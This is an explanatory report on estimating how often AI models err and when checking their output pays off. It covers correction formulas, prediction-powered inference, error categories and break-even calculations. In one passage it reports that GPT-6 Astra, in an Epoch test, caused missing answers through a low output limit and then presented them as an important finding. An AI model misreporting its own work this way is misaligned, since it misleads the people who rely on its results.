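Search, calculation and formal proof can all expose an error shared by every available model. They help most when the critic lacks the knowledge or skill to find the error unaided.

Search helped find the astrophysics citation errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. Skepthical, which had to read each cited paper, found 47% of them, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. It had no advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better and more of the planted errors were obvious to anyone familiar with the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Claude Code could also have fetched the cited papers, but it never did in the astrophysics runs. A company that wants its critic to check sources should therefore require it to search.

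In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 91% of the numerical errors when it could run programs, up from 79% when it couldn't, and 71% of the mathematical errors, up from 55%. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer calculations to check, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.5 did at least as well in mathematics without tools as Skepthical did with them, so a critic with tools isn't always better than a stronger model without them. However, a person can rerun the calculations that a critic makes with tools.

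The obvious way to check code is to run it. This immediately exposes an invented function, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

Formal proof is the strictest check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid step won't pass. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Formal proof also can't be used for most questions in law or medicine, because they can't be written as theorems.

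### Turning flags into an error rate

Suppose a critic flags 12% of a chatbot's answers. Earlier tests showed that it flags 80% of wrong answers (its catch rate) and 5% of correct ones (its false alarm rate). If the true error rate is *e*, the flags consist of 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones:

0.12 = 0.80 × *e* + 0.05 × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%. In general:

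error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong, and the critic flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 correct answers. More than a third of its 120 flags are therefore false, even though it flags only about one in twenty correct answers.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers, and shows that uncorrected marks are usually too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

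The estimated error rate is sensitive to the critic's false alarm and catch rates. With the same flags, the estimate would be 5.6% if the false alarm rate were 8% instead of 5%, and 12.7% if the catch rate were 60% instead of 80%. If the share of flags is below the assumed false alarm rate, the estimate is negative, which usually means that the false alarm rate was measured on different material.

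The formula uses the share of correct answers that the critic flags, which is 5% in the example. This is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 38% in the example and which Zubeldia and colleagues call the "false-positive rate". The share of flags that are false also changes with the error rate. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the same critic would flag 6.5% of all answers, and three quarters of those flags would be false.

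### Measuring the critic in each domain

A critic's catch rate and false alarm rate can differ greatly between domains, and even between models in the same domain. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this by having Mistral Large mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measures a critic's quality as its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, which is also the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that flags answers at random scores 0.

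In mathematics, Mistral Large scored 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. In biology, it scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell which of Gemma's answers were right. Dividing another figure by 0.09 multiplies any error in that figure by about 11.

Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but Mistral Large's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction formula with one set of rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. These are small models, and a stronger judge would probably do better. But the result is a clear reason not to measure a critic on one model's answers and apply the rates to another's.

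### Combining a few human marks with many machine marks

The firm needs people to mark some answers to measure how often the critic flags wrong and correct ones, and those marks already give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose its specialists mark 530 randomly chosen answers and find 50 wrong, or 9.4%. The critic flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and 24 of the 480 correct ones (5%). It also flags 12% of another 5,000 answers that nobody has marked.

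The correction formula gives an error rate of 9.3% for the 5,000 answers, with a 95% interval of about ±3.0 points, including the uncertainty in the critic's rates. The human marks alone give 9.4%, ±2.5 points, so the firm would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the critic's 5,000 extra marks.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same data. It starts with the human result and adjusts it if the critic's flags suggest that the human sample was unusual:

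error rate = human error rate + *λ* × (share flagged among unmarked answers − share flagged among human-marked answers)

*λ* is the weight given to the critic. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a formula for the best value, which is higher when the critic's flags match the human marks more closely. Here it is about 0.55. The critic flagged 12.1% of the human-marked answers and 12.0% of the unmarked ones, so the estimate stays at 9.4%, but the interval narrows to ±1.9 points. If the critic had flagged 14% of the unmarked answers, the estimate would rise to about 10.5%, because the specialists' sample would probably have contained fewer errors than usual.

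| Method | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 9.3% | ±3.0 points |
| Human marks alone | 9.4% | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.4% | ±1.9 points |

Using human marks alone, the specialists would have to mark about 900 answers instead of 530 to get an interval of ±1.9 points. Gao and colleagues show that, when there are many unmarked answers, the share of human marking saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and machine marks, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. If the critic is useless, the best *λ* is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human marks.

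Prediction-powered inference requires the human-marked answers to be a random sample from the same source as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it can give biased results when the two sets differ, whereas the correction formula still works if the critic's catch and false alarm rates are the same in both. The correction formula is therefore useful when the firm wants to reuse last month's measurements of the critic on a new batch with a different error rate. Fiedler's results favour prediction-powered inference when human marks are available for each model. In the biology comparison, no formula fully corrected for the poor judge. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true lead of 4.8.

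Using several critics doesn't remove the need for human marks. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every judge's vote as a separate result produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found none.

### Sorting errors by cause

An error rate doesn't show what went wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic model to sort wrong answers by cause. For each wrong answer, the critic receives the question, a reference answer if there is one, and some correct answers from other models. It lists the steps or facts that a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against the list and labels the first major error, since later errors often follow from it. A model then groups similar labels into categories and assigns each error to one.

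The researchers applied this to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets and found 17 categories of error. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by leaving out something the question required. Factual errors ranked eleventh. Many of the datasets test coding, table reading or reasoning, so factual errors are probably more common in ordinary questions to chatbots. Many of the models are also old. Even so, the high rank of omissions is a problem for claim-by-claim checking, which can't detect them.

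Domains with similar error rates can have different kinds of errors. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, models made a disproportionate number of factual errors in health, even more than in history, while mathematics and physics had similar mixes of errors. Failing a question also doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill being tested. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculating or leaving out part of the answer.

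The categories seem reasonable, though the evidence for them is limited. For GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, the method gave a breakdown similar to one people had produced by hand, in which 39% were reasoning errors and 35% came from missing knowledge. In another check, a model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time. This test is easy because a random category will often be obviously wrong.

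The firm could sort its 18 employment errors in the same way. If ten were outdated figures, five were missed exceptions and three were miscalculations, search might fix the outdated figures and a calculator might fix the miscalculations. The missed exceptions might need a specialist's checklist of the conditions each kind of answer must cover.

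## When does inaccuracy make a model useless?

The firm's specialists can now estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, but whether the firm should use it also depends on how much time a correct answer saves, how much harm a missed error does and how long a check takes. A model with a 30% error rate can be worth using for one task even though a model with a 2% error rate is useless for another. The best-known critics of language models mostly make narrower claims than that the models are useless. Their strongest practical objection is that checking the answers can take longer than doing the work without the model.

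### What the critics claim

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. They say that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so can't intend to tell the truth, or has something like intentions, which come from its being designed to produce text that resembles human writing. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model is wrong, whereas the same process produces both true and false sentences.

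This argument doesn't imply any particular error rate. The three philosophers accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, and they say that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it's right". Thermometers have no concern for truth either, but people rely on them because their readings match the temperature. The argument is a good reason to test a model before relying on it.

The philosophers also say that connecting a model to a database or search engine doesn't work very well. That was a fair description of the systems they discussed, but it is out of date. In the test by Fan and colleagues, search greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported medical claims.

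The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), are more concerned with what models replace. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, explains that fluent text makes it seem as if machines will soon provide medical diagnoses and personal tutoring. Bender and Hanna think this helps cut people off from social services. According to GeekWire, they advise people to use trusted sources instead of "text extruding machines", and to refuse some uses of AI outright. How good this advice is depends on whether the person has a trusted source to turn to.

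In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technology, argues that language models are unreliable and that many studies show poor returns on companies' spending on them. He grants that there is a case that models are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he says it is easy to argue that the technology has been a net detriment to society, citing phishing, disinformation and hacking among other harms. He adds that some of his friends have got a lot out of it, mainly for coding. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he calls for a boycott on the grounds that the technology is dangerous and lacks public consent.

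Even if Marcus is right about all of this, a model could still save an accountant an hour a day. A product can help its users while losing money for its investors or harming other people. Some of the harms he lists require models to be good at something.

The features of a question predict a model's errors fairly well, though not perfectly, so other critics are only partly right that nobody can anticipate them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false statements in legal work are a foreseeable engineering risk, which makes it harder for a lawyer who files one to claim to have been surprised.

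### What users reply

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made a widely read case for language models in *How I Use "AI"* (2024). He knows their flaws well because he has helped develop attacks on them. In a passage quoted in Simon Willison's blog entry *4th August 2024* (2024), Carlini says he used language models for at least a few hours a week for a year and became at least 50% faster at writing code. The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed him, describes his approach as asking what AI can do for each person rather than looking for one answer for everyone.

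One expert's experience refutes the claim that models are useless for everything, but it is weak evidence about other people, because Carlini can spot bad code and test code by running it. The 50% figure is also his own estimate, and people can misjudge how much time they save.

A more hostile reply, *"The AI Con" Con*, calls nearly everything in Bender and Hanna's book poorly reasoned or misleading and says that AI already writes better than most undergraduates. Even if that is true, writing quality doesn't address the complaint that AI makes false statements.

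In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) goes further than Carlini. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, he wrote that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of the projects he gave it, but the claim is too broad. Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2, answered about 22% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong only weeks earlier. People who use a model to recall obscure facts without search still have to worry about simple errors.

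### When checking takes too long

The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, argues that users can't skip checking without creating risks for themselves and for anyone they pass the output to. If so, the time it takes belongs in the calculation. His earlier essay *The Futzing Fraction* (2025) sets out the terms, using "Mallory" as the name of an AI product:

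- *H* is the time a person would take to do the task without Mallory.
- *W* is the time it takes to write a prompt.
- *I* is the time Mallory takes to respond.
- *C* is the time it takes to check the response.
- *E* is the price of the response, converted into working time.
- *P* is the probability that the response is correct.

Each attempt takes *W* + *I* + *C* + *E*. Someone who retries until an attempt succeeds needs 1/*P* attempts on average, so Mallory saves time only if (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*)/*P* is less than *H*.

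Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If writing the prompt takes 3 minutes, the response 2 and the check 10, and the price counts as 1 more minute, each attempt takes 16 minutes. Mallory saves time if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. If the check takes 40 minutes, each attempt takes 46, and Mallory has to succeed more than 77% of the time, so being right 75% of the time would not be enough.

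Chat models often repeat the same wrong answer, so repeated attempts may not be independent. But the break-even point is the same for someone who tries once and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. That person spends 16 minutes on the attempt and, with probability 1 − *P*, another 60 doing the task, so trying the model saves time on average only when *P* is above 27%.

Some tasks are much easier to check than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that this is why chatbots and image generators succeeded first, since anyone can see whether a picture is good. Checking is harder when the consequences take a long time to appear or when few experts can judge the work. For some tasks, checking is possible but not worth the expense.

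### What a missed error costs

The calculation so far assumes that a check finds every error. Suppose instead that a correct answer saves 10 minutes and an unnoticed error costs 120. With an error rate of *e*, the average gain from using the answers unchecked is:

10 × (1 − *e*) − 120 × *e*

The user saves time on average only if *e* is below 10/130, or 7.7%. At an error rate of 10%, the user gains an average of 9 minutes per question from correct answers and loses 12 to errors, a net loss of 3 minutes.

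Now suppose the user spends 2 minutes checking each answer and catches nine errors in ten. When they catch an error, they do the work the old way, so they lose only the time spent checking. Only 1% of the answers are now unnoticed errors, so the average gain is 9 − 1.2 − 2 = 5.8 minutes. With checking, the model saves time instead of wasting it, even though its error rate is the same.

The check takes 2 minutes and prevents an average loss of *e* × 0.9 × 120 minutes, so it is worthwhile only when the error rate *e* is above about 1.9%. Lefkowitz complains that ChatGPT's instruction to check "important info" doesn't specify what is important. By this calculation, information is important enough to check when the expected loss that the check prevents exceeds the time it takes.

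Different uses give very different results. In this table, every check catches nine errors in ten:

| Use | Error rate | Correct answer saves | Missed error costs | Check takes | Gain unchecked | Gain with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the title of a half-remembered film | 30% | 5 min | 1 min | 1 min | +3.2 min | +2.5 min |
| An ordinary question at work | 10% | 10 min | 120 min | 2 min | −3.0 min | +5.8 min |
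| The deadline for a legal claim | 2% | 10 min | 6,000 min | 9 min | −110.2 min | −11.2 min |

The model is useful for finding the film even though it is wrong nearly a third of the time. It is useless as a replacement for looking up the rule on the legal deadline, although it is wrong only one time in fifty. Even with a perfect 9-minute check, using the model would save only 0.8 minutes, because checking the deadline takes nearly as long as looking it up. Using the answer unchecked would be worthwhile only if the error rate were below about 0.17%.

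But the model may still be useful for checking a lawyer's answer about the deadline. Suppose a lawyer who looks up the rule gets it wrong 0.5% of the time, and these mistakes lose an average of 30 minutes per question across all questions. If the lawyer then spends a minute asking the model, and its errors are unrelated to the lawyer's, about 98% of the lawyer's mistakes will show up as disagreements between the two answers. After allowing for the extra minute and a few false alarms, the check saves about 28 minutes per question. The saving would be smaller if both answers came from the same outdated web page.

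In software, how much an error matters also depends on the use. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that developers have to understand the code they are responsible for. It makes exceptions for prototypes and for software that people write for themselves, where a fault usually does little damage.

### What the firm should do in each domain

The firm that tested its chatbot on tax, employment and contract questions can apply the same calculation to its results. The table assumes that an ordinary work question has the same costs in all three domains. The ranges come from the 95% intervals for the error rates.

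| Domain | Error rate | Gain unchecked | Gain with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 6% | +2.2 min (−3.3 to +5.5) | +6.7 min (5.8 to 7.2) |
| Employment | 15% | −9.5 min (−19.2 to −2.6) | +4.7 min (3.1 to 5.9) |
| Contract | 5% | +3.5 min (−20.7 to +8.8) | +6.9 min (2.8 to 7.8) |

Using the chatbot without checking its answers clearly loses time on employment questions. For tax and contracts, the firm can't tell whether it saves or loses time. With the check, the chatbot saves time in all three domains, even at the highest error rate in each range. The firm can therefore make a sound decision about contracts after testing only 20 questions, as long as it does check the answers and the check works as well as the firm thinks.

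The time lost to a missed error may also differ by domain. If it were 1,200 minutes in contract law instead of 120, the gain with the check would fall from 6.9 minutes to 1.5, and at the highest error rate in the range the firm would lose about 23 minutes per question.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case in which an easy and nearly perfect check makes an unreliable method useful. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's new AI produced a machine-checkable proof of it in 30 hours. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but writing out every step so that a computer can verify it is an enormous job.

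The number of mistakes a model makes while looking for a proof hardly matters, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps. Suppose a proof would take a person 1,000 hours, and a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts. If each attempt takes a minute of the person's time, the person will spend 100 minutes on average to get a proof. The model is then useful despite its failure rate, provided that the computing isn't too expensive and someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

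Most office work has no such check, but the example shows that a system that often makes mistakes can still do serious work.

### Results on real work

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the October results, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first. Their work met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

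A newer test had the same result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

These tests show that the models can't take over the tasks without supervision, but the models may still be useful for them. If an employee can revise a model's draft in an hour and would need three hours to write one, a draft that fails the standard still saves two hours. We can't tell from the 65% whether that happens, because the missing 35% might be quick to fix or might require starting again.

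One of the October failures would have been particularly harmful to miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

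Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. For many charts, a person can see at a glance whether the result is acceptable, so an occasional failure does little harm.

In tax work, a correct answer can still leave the client badly advised. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents by Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A reviewer who checked each sentence would have found no errors, but the agent didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed.

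Usefulness also depends greatly on the model. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Someone who had tried only one of those 13 could reasonably have called it useless for the job, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI in general was useless for it.

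### When the model does well and its users don't

A model can make far fewer errors in a test than people make when they use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

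The models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out important details and didn't always follow a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the result is a strong reason to measure error rates on the questions users actually type.

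Professionals can also fail to benefit. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access would have done better in this test by relying on the model more. But written cases are tidier than real ones, so this doesn't mean that doctors should defer to a chatbot in a clinic.

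People can be wrong about whether a model helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to time some of the work before putting "10 minutes saved" into the calculation.

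### The error rate of the alternative

The old way of answering an ordinary question at work usually produces some errors, but the calculation for such a question assumes it produces none. The physicists who supplied problems to Chandra and colleagues had made subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the reviewers OpenAI paid to check code missed many bugs that its models caught.

Suppose a busy colleague gets 5% of such questions wrong, and each error also loses 120 minutes. The colleague's errors then lose an average of 6 minutes per question. An unchecked model with a 10% error rate, which was 3 minutes worse per question than a perfect alternative, is therefore 3 minutes better than this colleague. The model's break-even error rate rises from 7.7% to 12.3%.

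A model can be worth using even if it makes twice as many errors as a person, because it is faster. But the model's errors and the person's may not be equally harmful. A colleague who is unsure will often say so, and may know that the client has a second property that nobody mentioned. The comparison also has to be with the person who would otherwise do the work. A chatbot that is worse than a tax specialist may still be better than the rushed web search that someone without a specialist would do, although Bean and colleagues' trial shows that this isn't guaranteed.

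Sometimes the alternative to a model is better for reasons besides accuracy. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a public defenders' office that explored using language models and found that they mishandled legal context and gave incomplete answers. The paper calls such failure rates "unacceptable in practice" when a person's case is at stake. It also warns that sending case details to a commercial model may expose them to disclosure, a risk that would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate.

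### Trusting the answers too much

Trusting a model everywhere is a mistake, as is dismissing it everywhere, and the evidence for each is often equally weak. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that its first ten answers will all be right. A user could easily conclude that checking is unnecessary, even though unchecked use would lose 3 minutes per question. The user would need 38 correct answers in a row, on a random sample of questions, to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 7.7%.

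Chatbots also tempt users to stop checking. *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* points out that trusting the output is one of the quickest ways to save time. Suppose the user who spent 2 minutes on each check starts to skim the answers for 30 seconds and catches only two errors in ten. The average gain of 5.8 minutes becomes a loss of 1.1 minutes. The user probably won't notice, because each answer now seems to take less time. Lefkowitz suggests that chatbots should put a checkbox next to every claim, which would at least show users what they haven't checked.

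Penalties can keep people checking AI output. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalty for not checking outweighs the effort of doing it. Invented citations still reach courts, so the penalties don't work on everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that where no one imposes a penalty, companies will increasingly use AI output unchecked, because the cost of producing it falls much faster than the cost of checking it. This prediction comes from an economic model, not from data on company behavior, but companies do have the incentive it describes.

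### How to word a claim about accuracy

Exaggeration about AI is older than language models. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech recognition in the 1990s, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that for decades he and his colleagues kept promising natural conversation with machines within a few years. He thinks today's technology is real and powerful, but that much of what people say about it isn't true.

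A claim about accuracy is testable if it specifies the model, the task, the domain, the error or success rate, a range for that rate and the date. Here are three exaggerated statements, each with a testable version.

According to Latent Space, Greg Brockman of OpenAI greeted the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the words "AGI is here." "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition. A calibrated version would be: "In a test published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra with web search solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, or 98% (95% interval: 89.5% to 99.6%)." This is still remarkable, and it doesn't conflict with Epoch's finding in the same month that Astra's work fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee.

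Lefkowitz calls it a universally acknowledged truth that "AIs cannot reliably provide information." A calibrated version would be: "At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, without web search, gave wrong answers to about 5% (roughly 4% to 6%) of AA-Omniscience's difficult questions in six domains, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so for about 22% (roughly 20% to 24%)." Whether 5% wrong answers is reliable enough depends on the use. It would be good enough for unchecked use on the ordinary work question, but far too many for the legal deadline.

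*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* reports that some of the lawyers whom courts sanctioned had thought their chatbot was as good as a legal database. A calibrated claim would be that, in a test published in 2026, 33% of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made on legal questions, using web search, lacked support in the sources it cited (roughly 28% to 38%). The range assumes 1,500 claims from 100 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same conversation.

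Companies sometimes come close to this standard. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. This report includes the model, task, rate and speed, and lacks only a range. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* specifies the domain in its title, which is more useful to a programmer than knowing that Astra ranks first overall.

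The date is easy to leave out and can matter more than the range. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% later that year. "Claude can't do research mathematics" would have been a defensible summary of the first result, but it would have been badly wrong a few months later.
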